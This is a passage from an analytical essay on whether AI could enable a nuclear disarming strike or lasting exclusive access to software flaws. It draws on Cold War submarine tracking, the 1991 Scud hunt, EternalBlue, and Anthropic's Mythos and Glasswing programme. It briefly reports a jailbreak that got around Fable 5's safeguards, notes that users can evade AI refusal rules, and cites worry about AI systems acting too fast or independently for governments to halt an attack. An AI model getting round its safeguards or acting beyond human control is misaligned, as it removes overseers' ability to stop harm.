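These figures assume that failures are independent, as when one launcher happens to drive off and another survives a near miss. In practice, many failures would have a common cause. A new kind of camouflage might hide every launcher that used it, or an alert might send all the launchers out of their garages an hour before the attack.

Suppose the attacker's software has a 90% chance of working as intended, in which case the attacker destroys each launcher with probability 99.9%. If the software has a hidden fault, that probability is 50%. On average the attacker still destroys 95 launchers out of 100, but the chance of destroying all of them is 81%, compared with 0.6% when failures are independent. The attacker also faces a 10% chance that about 50 launchers survive.

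Connected failures therefore make both a perfect attack and a disastrous one more likely than the simple calculation suggests. The attacker needs to know how likely the hidden fault is, which is hard to learn by testing the system on one launcher at a time.

The defender can make a disarming strike less likely to succeed by hiding its weapons in several ways. If it keeps some on submarines, some on lorries and some on aircraft, the attacker needs a method for each. If each method has an independent 10% chance of a serious fault, the chance that all three work is about 73%, and ordinary misses would lower the attacker's chance of success further.

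### Following Soviet submarines

During the Cold War, the United States came closer to tracking Soviet missile submarines than most people outside its navy realised. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union began regular patrols with a new class of missile submarine, which NATO called the Yankee. Its missiles had a range of about 2,400 km, so it had to cross the ocean to threaten most American cities. The Yankees were also noisy, and American microphones on the sea floor could detect them from far away. American attack submarines followed some of them so closely that they could have sunk them at the start of a war. In 1969 USS *Lapon* followed one Yankee for about six weeks.

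From 1972 the US Navy used an early form of sensor fusion, combining sound recordings, intercepted radio and radar signals, and photographs in a worldwide network of intelligence centres. *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy* (Ford and Rosenberg, 2005) describes the result as an integrated "God's-eye view" for commanders at sea.

*Shadowing Soviet subs during the cold war*, a blog post quoting a book on these operations, says that the Americans at one time shadowed most Soviet Yankee-class submarines without their crews knowing. This depended on the submarines staying noisy and patrolling in the open sea, and on their crews not realising how often they were followed. The Soviet Union eventually changed all three conditions.

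John Walker's spy ring ended the secrecy around American tracking of Soviet submarines. Walker, a communications specialist, offered his services to the Soviet embassy in Washington in late 1967. He and the people he recruited sold the Soviet Union keys to American naval ciphers until his arrest in 1985. From the decrypted messages, Soviet officers could learn how often the Americans knew where Soviet submarines were.

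Soviet submarines also no longer had to cross the ocean. The first Delta-class submarine entered service in the early 1970s with missiles that could travel about 7,800 km, far enough to hit the United States from waters near the Soviet coast. Soviet engineers had started developing these missiles several years before Walker began spying, so he cannot have been the original reason for them, and a longer range had obvious advantages anyway. But his information probably gave the Soviet Union a stronger reason to keep its submarines near home and to make them quieter. The submarines became quieter from the late 1970s. Precision milling machines that Japanese and Norwegian companies sold illegally to the Soviet Union in the early 1980s helped it make quieter propellers.

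The Americans learned about the new arrangement from their own secret sources. Ford and Rosenberg describe "deep penetrations" of the Soviet leadership in the late 1970s, mostly through intercepted signals, but the details were still classified when they wrote. For several years, each navy had a secret source of information about the other. The American sources showed that the Soviet Navy's first task in a war would be to protect its missile submarines in "bastions", defended areas such as the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk. American admirals had expected the Soviet Navy to attack shipping in the Atlantic, as Germany had done, and were slow to accept the evidence.

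The US Navy then planned to send its own submarines into the bastions. But knowing which sea a submarine occupies is much less useful for a disarming strike than having an attack submarine trailing it. The attackers would have had to search defended waters for quieter boats, and the search would have warned the Soviet Union.

### How great the advantage was

In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, Long and Green (2015) argue that American intelligence on submarines and mobile missiles was much better than most experts had believed, both during the Cold War and afterwards, and that second-strike forces were far more vulnerable as a result. In *Article Review 41*, Ross (2015) praises their evidence but predicts that critics will object to how often Long and Green describe American capabilities with words such as "likely" and "could have". He also notes that the two explicitly decline to make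 some stronger claims.

Good intelligence on Soviet submarines does not show that a disarming strike would have worked. Each Yankee-class submarine carried 16 missiles. If ten of these submarines were at sea and the United States had a 90% chance of sinking each before it fired, it would have had a 35% chance of sinking all ten. The Soviet Union also had more than a thousand missiles on land. Tracking the submarines would have greatly reduced the damage from a Soviet attack, but no president could have counted on escaping retaliation.

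The case still suggests that a country may not notice when its submarines become easy to find. The Soviet Union sent Yankee-class submarines across the Atlantic for years while American submarines followed them. It learned how serious the problem was partly because an American sold it the information.

### Searching for Iraqi missiles in 1991

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, to show what a technological lead can do. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks. But it almost completely failed to find and destroy Iraq's mobile missile launchers.

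During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired 88 Scud missiles, mainly at Israel and Saudi Arabia. The coalition controlled the air, and Iraq attacked Israel from its western region, much of which is open desert. Aircraft patrolled the launch areas every night, and special forces searched on the ground. According to the Gulf War Air Power Survey, the US Air Force's official study, the coalition made nearly 1,500 strikes on targets connected with the missiles, although many of these were fixed sites or possible hiding places. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 mobile launchers and special forces about 20 more, but American intelligence had estimated before the war that Iraq had about three dozen.

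The survey found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed even one Iraqi mobile launcher. Aircrews had probably hit decoys, fuel lorries and other vehicles. Patrolling aircrews saw a missile being launched on 42 occasions, but they located the launcher well enough to attack it on only eight of them. The Iraqi crews drove away within minutes, and at night a launcher looked much like any other large lorry from the air.

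The search had some effect. Iraq fired about five missiles a day in the first ten days of the war but only one or two a day after that, probably because its crews had to spend more time hiding. The lower rate reduced the damage, but Iraq could still fire missiles until the war ended. If they had carried nuclear warheads, even one or two a day would have been catastrophic.

An attacker today would have far better tools. Drones can watch a road for a day at a time, and AI can examine their video as it arrives. Even so, Iran was still attacking American forces nine months after the AI-assisted air campaign of 2026 began. This is only rough evidence about a nuclear force, because Iran's remaining weapons include short-range drones and missiles that are easier to hide or replace than a nuclear launcher. But the United States had more time than a disarming strike would allow, and it could look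 for launchers after they fired. An attacker trying to disarm a nuclear power would have to find the launchers before they fired.

### Why an attacker could not be confident

Fearon's main objection is that nobody could test a disarming strike. Thousands of sensors, missiles, computers and people would have to work correctly on the first attempt and at almost the same moment. An air traffic system is also very complex, but its operators learn from millions of flights, while the attacker would have only simulations.

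An attacker can test parts of the attack. The US Navy learned that it could follow a Soviet Yankee-class missile submarine by doing so for weeks, and a country can practise finding its own submarines. Such tests would show how often the attacker misses a single submarine. They would reveal much less about what could make it miss many at once, such as how the opponent would send more submarines to sea and change its routines in a crisis.

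Geist, who proposed fog-of-war machines, doubts that more data would solve the problem. Lin (2025) explains part of the reasoning in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of Geist's 2023 book. The attacker needs a theory of which sources are reliable to decide which data to ignore. More data cannot simply supply that theory, because the attacker would not know whether to trust the new data either.

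Geist's argument about the difficulty of combining data is also stronger here than for ordinary targeting, because approximate answers are much less helpful for a disarming strike. A program that quickly finds 95 out of 100 targets would be very useful to a general attacking supply lorries, but a disarming strike must destroy every launcher, including the five the program missed. Lin points out, however, that the argument applies only to the hardest possible cases, which may never arise in practice. If launchers are few and far apart, finding them all may be fairly easy.

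An attacker might disable the networks that control the weapons instead of finding the weapons themselves. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of a podcast interview with two researchers, presents a cyberattack as perhaps the most plausible way to prevent retaliation. The attack would only have to delay the order to retaliate long enough for the attacker to destroy submarines and launchers. But testing it on the real network could accidentally start a war, and some states have systems designed to retaliate even after losing their leaders. Fearon adds that nuclear powers can separate their control systems more strictly from other networks.

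### Countermeasures and other ways to deliver a bomb

Fearon and Geist think it unreasonable to assume that one side's technology will improve while the other side does nothing. Lin gives the example of ballistic missiles, which acquired multiple warheads and devices for confusing defences when the superpowers began to build missile defences. The side hiding its forces also has an advantage in testing, because it can try to find them itself and then fix whatever gave them away.

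A country worried about its missiles could deliver its warheads by other means. Fearon suggests smuggling small nuclear devices into the opponent's territory in advance, as criminals smuggle drugs, or hiding them on the seabed. Concern about American missile defence appears to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can cross an ocean by itself. Fearon also passes on a colleague's suggestion that countries afraid of their missile submarines being found in the ocean could keep them in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy submarines could not reach them.

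Some of these measures are cheap, but several are dangerous. A bomb hidden in a foreign city might be stolen, found or set off by mistake. Missiles that need no further instructions after launch are safe from interference but cannot be called back. Fearon accepts that efforts to restore a second-strike force could be expensive and create new dangers. He argues that an attacker could not escape retaliation, but he does not claim that the world would be as safe as before.

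Countermeasures also take time, and a country cannot respond to a weakness it does not know about. A country whose submarines were secretly being followed might continue its usual patrols for years, as the Soviet Union did. This delay is the best reply to Geist and Fearon, and the reply would be stronger still if AI let one side improve its search methods every few months while the other took ten years to design a submarine. A careful defender can reduce the risk by assuming that some of its methods have already failed, which is one reason to keep several kinds of weapon.

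Supporters of the disarming-strike claim can also reply that nobody knows what superintelligence could do. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, compare people speculating about this to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon answers that if AI may have any power that physics allows, including control of people's minds, there is no way to choose between policies. Even racing for it would then make little sense, since no government could be trusted with such power. Rendall and colleagues rightly object that a threat can be hard to imagine without being unlikely, though the difficulty of imagining it is not evidence that it is likely. For AI that mainly improves sensors and analysis, Fearon and Geist have the better case when the target is a large, varied and alert nuclear force. Their case is much weaker for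 a small force that relies on one kind of hiding place.

### The danger of believing it

The belief that AI will make a disarming strike possible could cause a war even if it is false. Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, argues that what leaders believe about AI matters more for peace than what it can really do. A government that believes its rival is about to gain the power to disarm it may launch a preventive attack on the rival's data centres, chip factories or researchers.

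Mueller compares the position Chinese leaders might face if they were losing an AI race to that of Japan in 1941, when strategic desperation led it into a disastrous war. Fearon uses the same logic to explain why a declining state may fight now rather than face a stronger opponent later. But Mueller adds that China might be content to let the United States develop the technology first and then copy it, in which case espionage would be more useful to China than an attack.

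Rendall and colleagues give other reasons to doubt that anyone would start a preventive war. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and attacking a few data centres might not stop a rival's AI programme. They also find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over research that looks harmless. They think the danger would be greater if AI systems were visibly improving themselves at great speed. The United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and a government might do so again to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They also worry about Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

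A crisis that began for some other reason could be more dangerous. Rendall and colleagues write that even unjustified worries about a first strike might make states "quick on the trigger". Suppose, for example, that a government rates the harm from being hit first at 100, the harm from striking first and then suffering retaliation at 60, and the harm if neither side attacks at zero. It should strike only if it thinks the chance of a rival attack is above 60%.

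Now its advisers report that AI has found most of the rival's weapons. The government revises its estimate of the harm from striking first to 30, so a 30% chance of a rival attack is enough to justify striking. The rival may guess this and become readier to attack too, which increases the first government's fear. All of this can happen even if the AI is wrong. If it has mistaken decoys for launchers and the government strikes, the rival can retaliate with the launchers that the AI missed.

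Fearon thinks a deliberate peacetime attack is unlikely because few leaders would see a gain worth the risk. He considers mutual fear during an intense crisis the more likely danger, and he recommends making second-strike forces harder to destroy. This is good advice for a country's own force, but the country may also benefit if its rival's force is safe, because a rival confident that it can retaliate has less reason to launch quickly.

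### Proposals for reassurance

If fear of a disarming strike can cause a war, the country that leads in AI has a reason to reassure the others. Aschenbrenner proposed offering China a bargain once it was clear that the United States would win the AI race. The United States would promise "noninterference in their affairs" and share the peaceful benefits of AI, and China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology (quoted in Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*). A weakness of this plan is that China would receive the promise when it had the most reason to fear the United States and the least power to punish it for breaking its word.

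*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how a United States that might one day be strong enough to threaten its rivals' survival could make a believable promise not to do so. Spending a lot of money to prove good intentions would not work well, because an aggressive government would pay just as readily to avoid a preventive war and conquer its rivals later. A public promise would put the country's reputation at risk, but a country that dominated the world might no longer care much about its reputation.

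They see more promise in making aggression expensive. For example, the United States could deposit valuable assets with a third party and forfeit them if it broke its promise. The deposit would have to be very large, because $1 trillion would not restrain a government that valued world domination at $50 trillion. Intentions can also change, and one president's promise may mean little to the next.

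Developers could also build AI systems that refuse to help threaten another country's survival. They already write documents describing how their models should behave, and they could add respect for other countries' sovereignty. But users can often get around such rules. A rival would also need to know that the United States had no secret AI system without these rules, and it might have to monitor large numbers of American computers to find out.

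Patell and Guest are more hopeful about an uncertain rival. Suppose China thinks there is a 50% chance that AI could make a disarming strike possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get such AI first, and a 40% chance that the United States would then use it to destroy the Chinese state. The overall risk is 10%. If a preventive attack carries an 8% risk of an equally bad outcome, China has a reason to attack. Modest reassurance that lowered the 40% estimate to 20% would halve the overall risk to 5% and make waiting the better choice, even without proof that the United States was harmless.

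They also point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the peace rather than to win a war. A Chinese analyst could find counterexamples, including the US plan to hunt Soviet missile submarines in their home waters. Lonergan (2025) adds in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* that reassurance becomes harder if AI systems act so fast or so independently that a government could not stop an attack after its opponent had backed down.

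Hendrycks and colleagues rely more on threats than promises in their proposal for "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which each great power can sabotage a rival's attempt to gain overwhelming power through AI. Mueller discusses a related form of reassurance, in which the United States would deliberately leave its AI industry open to attack. He says this would be difficult to arrange because the industry is large, has many duplicate parts and belongs mostly to private companies. Lonergan doubts that governments could agree on what signs show that a rival is close to superintelligence, which makes it hard to say what would trigger the sabotage.

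Mueller's own suggestions are more modest. He recommends talks between the United States and China on shared risks, and better ways of identifying who was behind a covert attack. He also advises the leading country not to exaggerate what its AI could do in a war. The US government may find this last advice hard to follow, because AI companies have more influence than it does on what people expect of the technology, and high expectations help them attract investors.

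## Ending exclusive access: software flaws found by AI

A hacker may need to know only one thing, such as a flaw in software the target uses, whereas a disarming strike would require knowing where hundreds of weapons are at the same time. Some strategists expect AI to find so many of these flaws that its owner could build a lasting secret stockpile.

A zero-day flaw is one that the software's maker does not yet know about. The advantage it gives is almost purely informational, because an attacker may have no better computers than the target and still know where the flaw is. Once the maker learns of the flaw, it can publish a patch to fix it, and the attacker's knowledge becomes useless against everyone who installs the patch.

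Rival countries often run the same software, so a government that keeps a flaw secret leaves its own hospitals and companies exposed to anyone else who finds it. Britain did not face this risk when it kept its breaking of Enigma secret, because it did not use Enigma for its own messages.

### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was a program that the NSA wrote to exploit a flaw in the way Microsoft Windows shares files and printers over a network. An attacker could use it to take over a computer without the user clicking on anything. The *Washington Post* reported in 2017 that the NSA had used it for more than five years and gained a great deal of intelligence. Some officials had wondered whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft, but the agency kept it secret.

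In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools. The NSA then reportedly warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. A month later the group published EternalBlue.

On 12 May, 59 days after the patch, attackers released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread between computers and lock their files for ransom. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted around a third of England's hospital trusts. The United States later blamed North Korea. In June the Russian military released NotPetya, which also used EternalBlue. It was aimed at Ukraine but spread to companies around the world, and the White House put the damage at more than $10 billion.

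Most of WannaCry's victims could have installed the patch but had not. NotPetya was harder to stop because it also stole passwords, which let it spread from one unpatched computer to patched ones on the same network. The NSA benefited from the flaw for years, but much of the harm fell on people who did not know the flaw existed.

### How long a stockpile lasts

If other people find a share *r* of a stockpile's flaws each year, the share still secret after *t* years is (1 − *r*)<sup>*t*</sup>. The table gives results for different values of *r*. The last column is for an attack that needs four separate flaws, as Stuxnet did.

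| Found by others each year | Half remain after | Still secret after five years | Chance that four flaws all last a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 11 years | 73% | 78% |
| 20% | 3.1 years | 33% | 41% |
| One third | 1.7 years | 13% | 20% |
| 50% | 1 year | 3% | 6% |

At 6%, the NSA's five years with EternalBlue would have been unremarkable. At 50%, they would have been extremely lucky.

Most estimates from before AI were at the low end. In 2017 two researchers at RAND studied about 200 exploits (programs that use a flaw) belonging to a private group, and found that outsiders publicly disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws these used in a year. They also estimated that an exploit lasts about seven years on average. A constant rate of 5.7% a year would imply about 17 years, so the rate is only a rough guide.

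*Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017) used records of more than 2,600 flaws and concluded that rediscovery was more common than the previously reported 1% to 9%. A revised version, with more than 4,300 flaws, estimated that 15% to 20% were rediscovered within a year. The RAND figure may be lower because it came from flaws that skilled people had chosen to keep, which were probably hard to find. The RAND figure also left out people who found a flaw and kept it secret, who should worry a government most.

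Nobody appears to have published a comparable yearly rate of rediscovery since AI models became good at finding flaws, but the people who receive reports think it has become much more common. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, wrote in May 2026 that if someone finds a bug with AI tools, somebody else has probably found it too (Help Net Security, *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*, 2026). Lang (2026), an engineer at the software company Red Hat, described independent groups reporting the same flaw while it was still secret. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimated that perhaps a third of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, are reported more than once.

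Bagnall does not say how far apart the reports were, so his figure of one third is not a yearly rate. Others would find half of a stockpile of such flaws in 1.7 years if the repeats arrive within a year, or in only about five months if they arrive within three months. A government could keep its flaws exclusive for longer than either estimate by stockpiling only those that common AI tools miss.

Faster rediscovery changes which flaws are worth keeping secret. Suppose a flaw gives an agency intelligence worth 10 units a year, but its country would lose 100 units if an enemy found it. The agency should keep the flaw secret if an enemy has less than a 10% chance of finding it that year, and otherwise tell the software's maker. In Axelrod and Iliev's timing model, faster rediscovery is also a reason to use a flaw sooner.

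AI can add to a stockpile of flaws as well as deplete it. A holder that each year finds 100 new flaws and loses 6% of its stock will eventually have about 1,700. If the annual loss rises to 50%, the stock settles at 200. But if AI also lets the holder find 1,000 a year, the stock settles at 2,000, larger than before. Most of those flaws would be less than two years old, so the advantage would last only while the holder kept finding flaws faster than others did. It would also shrink if programmers used the same AI to avoid introducing flaws.

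### Mythos and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that found flaws in almost every program its researchers tried. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave access to organisations that could use the model to repair important software, rather than releasing it to the public. Anthropic named launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations.

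Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated as serious. Mozilla had fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project on 2 June, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. In October the company merged Glasswing with its scheme for checking individual security professionals, creating three levels of access, as Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI*.

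Outsiders can't easily check what companies fix in their private software. They can see more of Anthropic's work on open-source software, whose code anyone may read and volunteers often maintain. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
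| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

More than half of the reports went to maintainers without an outside check, so some of them will be mistaken.

A week later, the security company VulnCheck gave a harsher account in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counting only 217 flaws that Anthropic's ledger marked as fixed. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that another 4,866 were reported to maintainers. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared VulnCheck's count with the count of 629 and found that the 629 include the 217 as well as patches that the ledger did not list as fixed.

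The dashboard is a better measure of progress than the ledger. VulnCheck emphasized that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between September and November, but the dashboard's count of patches rose from 421 (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*) to 629 over roughly the same period. The dashboard shows patches for 12% of reported flaws, up from 6% in May, so maintainers are slowly catching up, but most of the flaws are still open.

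VulnCheck also misread the ledger's 1,654 duplicates as evidence that other people had found the same flaws. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that Anthropic itself listed twice. Garrity's September post provides better evidence of rediscovery, identifying 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

The criticism of the reports' quality is stronger. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% of the same flaws that way. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports. He judged that 19 were not security flaws and six were minor, and he had not yet decided on the other nine.

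VulnCheck knew of attackers exploiting only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. This is reassuring about the published flaws, but we cannot infer from it how useful the unpublished ones would be to an attacker.

Human checking is the main delay. By October, people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Anthropic therefore knows about many possible flaws in other people's software, even if it does not want this knowledge.

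The ledger also partly solves an old problem, that proving you hold a secret usually requires revealing it. For each flaw, Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters calculated from the full description. Nobody can work back from the hash to the flaw, but when the company later publishes the description, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm the match. A government could likewise prove that it had known of a flaw on a given date. It could not use the hash to threaten anyone before publishing the description, because nobody could tell it from a hash of nonsense.

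### How exclusive Mythos was

Soon after the announcement, Fort tested whether cheaper models could find the same flaws, reporting the results in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Fort founded AISLE, which sells a competing system. He took a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had presented as a showcase, extracted the faulty function, and gave it to eight small or inexpensive models. All eight found the flaw. The smallest model cost 11 cents per million tokens, the word fragments in which AI companies measure text.

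Showing a model the right function removes most of the search. Fort later gave six models the corrected code three times each. Only one recognised the code as safe all three times, while three reported a flaw every time. Anyone using those models to search a whole operating system would have to sort through an enormous number of false alarms.

David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, set a harder test. They gave three models the files containing six flaws linked to Mythos, up to about 4,500 lines of code, without saying what was wrong. Each model had three attempts at each flaw. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 5 of its 18 attempts, a Claude model in 1 and the Chinese model Kimi K2 in none. Much of the difficulty lies in knowing where to look, since Kimi K2 had found the FreeBSD flaw when Fort showed it only the flawed function.

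A good search program can supply some of that help. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that a simple scanner using small models found the FreeBSD flaw without anyone pointing it to the function. The scanner also found new FreeBSD bugs, which the maintainers confirmed. These are stronger evidence because AISLE already knew about the first flaw. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort adds that Anthropic was credited with finding a flaw in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the web's traffic, that AISLE had reported and fixed 63 days earlier.

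These tests suggest that other models could find some of the same flaws as Mythos, particularly the simpler ones, but that Mythos was better at finding difficult flaws and turning them into working attacks. Fort concedes that none of the models he tested produced the method Mythos used to exploit the FreeBSD flaw.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

By June Anthropic had two newer models. It had released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against misuse, and it called Mythos 5 its strongest model for cybersecurity. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic could comply only by switching both off for every customer.

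Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government seemed worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around Fable's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration in which the jailbroken model found a few minor, already known flaws, and said that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them too. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but Fort's results make the claim plausible for simple flaws.

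Two weeks later the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again (Fortune, 2026). By 1 July Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

The order could stop people from using the two models, but they kept what they had already learned from them, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. It also stopped defenders from using the withdrawn models to look for flaws. No public evidence shows whether the order prevented an attack. It shows that a company's access to its own most valuable model can depend on a government's decision, much as Ukraine's access to American intelligence did.

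### Whether AI has weakened ciphers in use

AI has found weaknesses in cryptography that people rely on, but there is no public evidence that anyone has used them to read a message. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed these weaknesses in December but have not said which schemes they affect or how much easier they make an attack. The attacks that Anthropic published in July did not affect any cryptography in use.

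The NSA's advice to adopt post-quantum cryptography faster suggests that the problem is in public-key cryptography, since the new schemes mainly replace that. Nobody has announced a practical attack on full AES, which protects most stored data, and most transmitted data once two computers have agreed on a key.

Many other flaws on Anthropic's dashboard are in cryptographic software, but these are programming mistakes that leave the ciphers intact. The best-known was in wolfSSL, which billions of devices use. An attacker could have used it to forge the certificate that identifies a website and pass off a fake bank site as real, which can be as bad for the victim as a broken cipher.

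A flaw in one program is much easier to repair than a weakness in the mathematics of a widely used cryptographic scheme. The makers of wolfSSL could correct their program without changing anyone else's. A mathematical weakness affects every program that uses the scheme, and the computers at both ends of a connection must switch to a different scheme. Switching can take years and cannot protect messages that an adversary has already recorded.

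### Ways to end exclusive access

**Patching** helps everyone who installs the patch, including the holder's rivals. Anthropic said in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos. The true average is probably longer, because most of the flaws were still unpatched and the figure could include only those already fixed. WannaCry showed that installing a patch can take much longer than that.

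Attackers can also use a patch to find the flaw it fixes. Bagnall notes that language models make it easier to write an exploit from a patch or an announcement, so people who install patches late are in more danger than before. Installing them quickly has its own risks. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, cite a series of outages in November, at Microsoft, the NSA and elsewhere, as a sign that hurried patches were breaking systems. The Associated Press reported that officials and the companies had no evidence of a common cause, although the director of national intelligence blamed patching for the NSA's outage.

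AI could also speed up patch writing, but it is less reliable at writing patches than at finding flaws. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested two leading models on repairing six complicated flaws under a range of conditions. The models seldom closed every route of attack without damaging something else. The six flaws were unusually hard, so the models may do better on ordinary ones.

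Publishing a flaw ends exclusive access at once, but if there is no patch, skilled attackers benefit first and ordinary users last. Researchers therefore usually give the software's maker 90 days before they publish. This delay protects users only if the flaw stays secret, which AI has made less likely. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents found an exploit before the patch came out, when he knew only roughly what the flaw was. If so little information is enough, the December announcement about cryptography may have helped other laboratories by revealing that there was something to find.

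A country that catches an opponent using a software flaw can report it privately to the maker. Once the maker fixes the flaw, the opponent can no longer use it anywhere, including in places the country cannot see. By contrast, the American disclosures in 2022 exposed Russia's plan to invade Ukraine but left Russia able to carry it out.

**Building an equivalent model** takes longer but affects far more than one flaw. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as good as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. A country with such a model could search its own software and patch what it found, without knowing which flaws its opponent was keeping secret. It could also find flaws to use against others. Imitation can be faster when the follower knows what to aim for. According to the *New York Times*, OpenAI replicated Anthropic's cryptographic finding in only about a month.

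Even a very good equivalent model might leave the opponent with enough flaws to attack. Suppose the opponent knows of 100 flaws in a country's systems, and the country's model finds 80 of them. The opponent still has 20 and may need only one. The defender must therefore find nearly all of the flaws, just as an attacker attempting a disarming strike must find nearly all of the enemy's weapons. The defender can also design its networks so that a single flaw does not give access to everything, which helps even against flaws that nobody has found yet.

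**Espionage** can be the fastest method, because copying a file may take only minutes. Only the thief gains access, and the original holder may still believe that its access is exclusive. A spy could steal a list of flaws that maintainers had not yet fixed, such as the roughly 4,500 that Anthropic had reported by November. A spy could also steal the model and use it to find more flaws.

Each new organisation with access to a model is another possible way in for a spy. If each had an independent 1% chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that none would is 61% with 50 organisations and 13% with 200. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing, it helped more defenders but probably made Mythos harder to protect.

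A spy may be able to copy hacking tools without breaking in, by observing an attack that uses them. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a hacking group linked to China was using versions of the NSA's tools by March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers published anything. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed them after observing an American attack.
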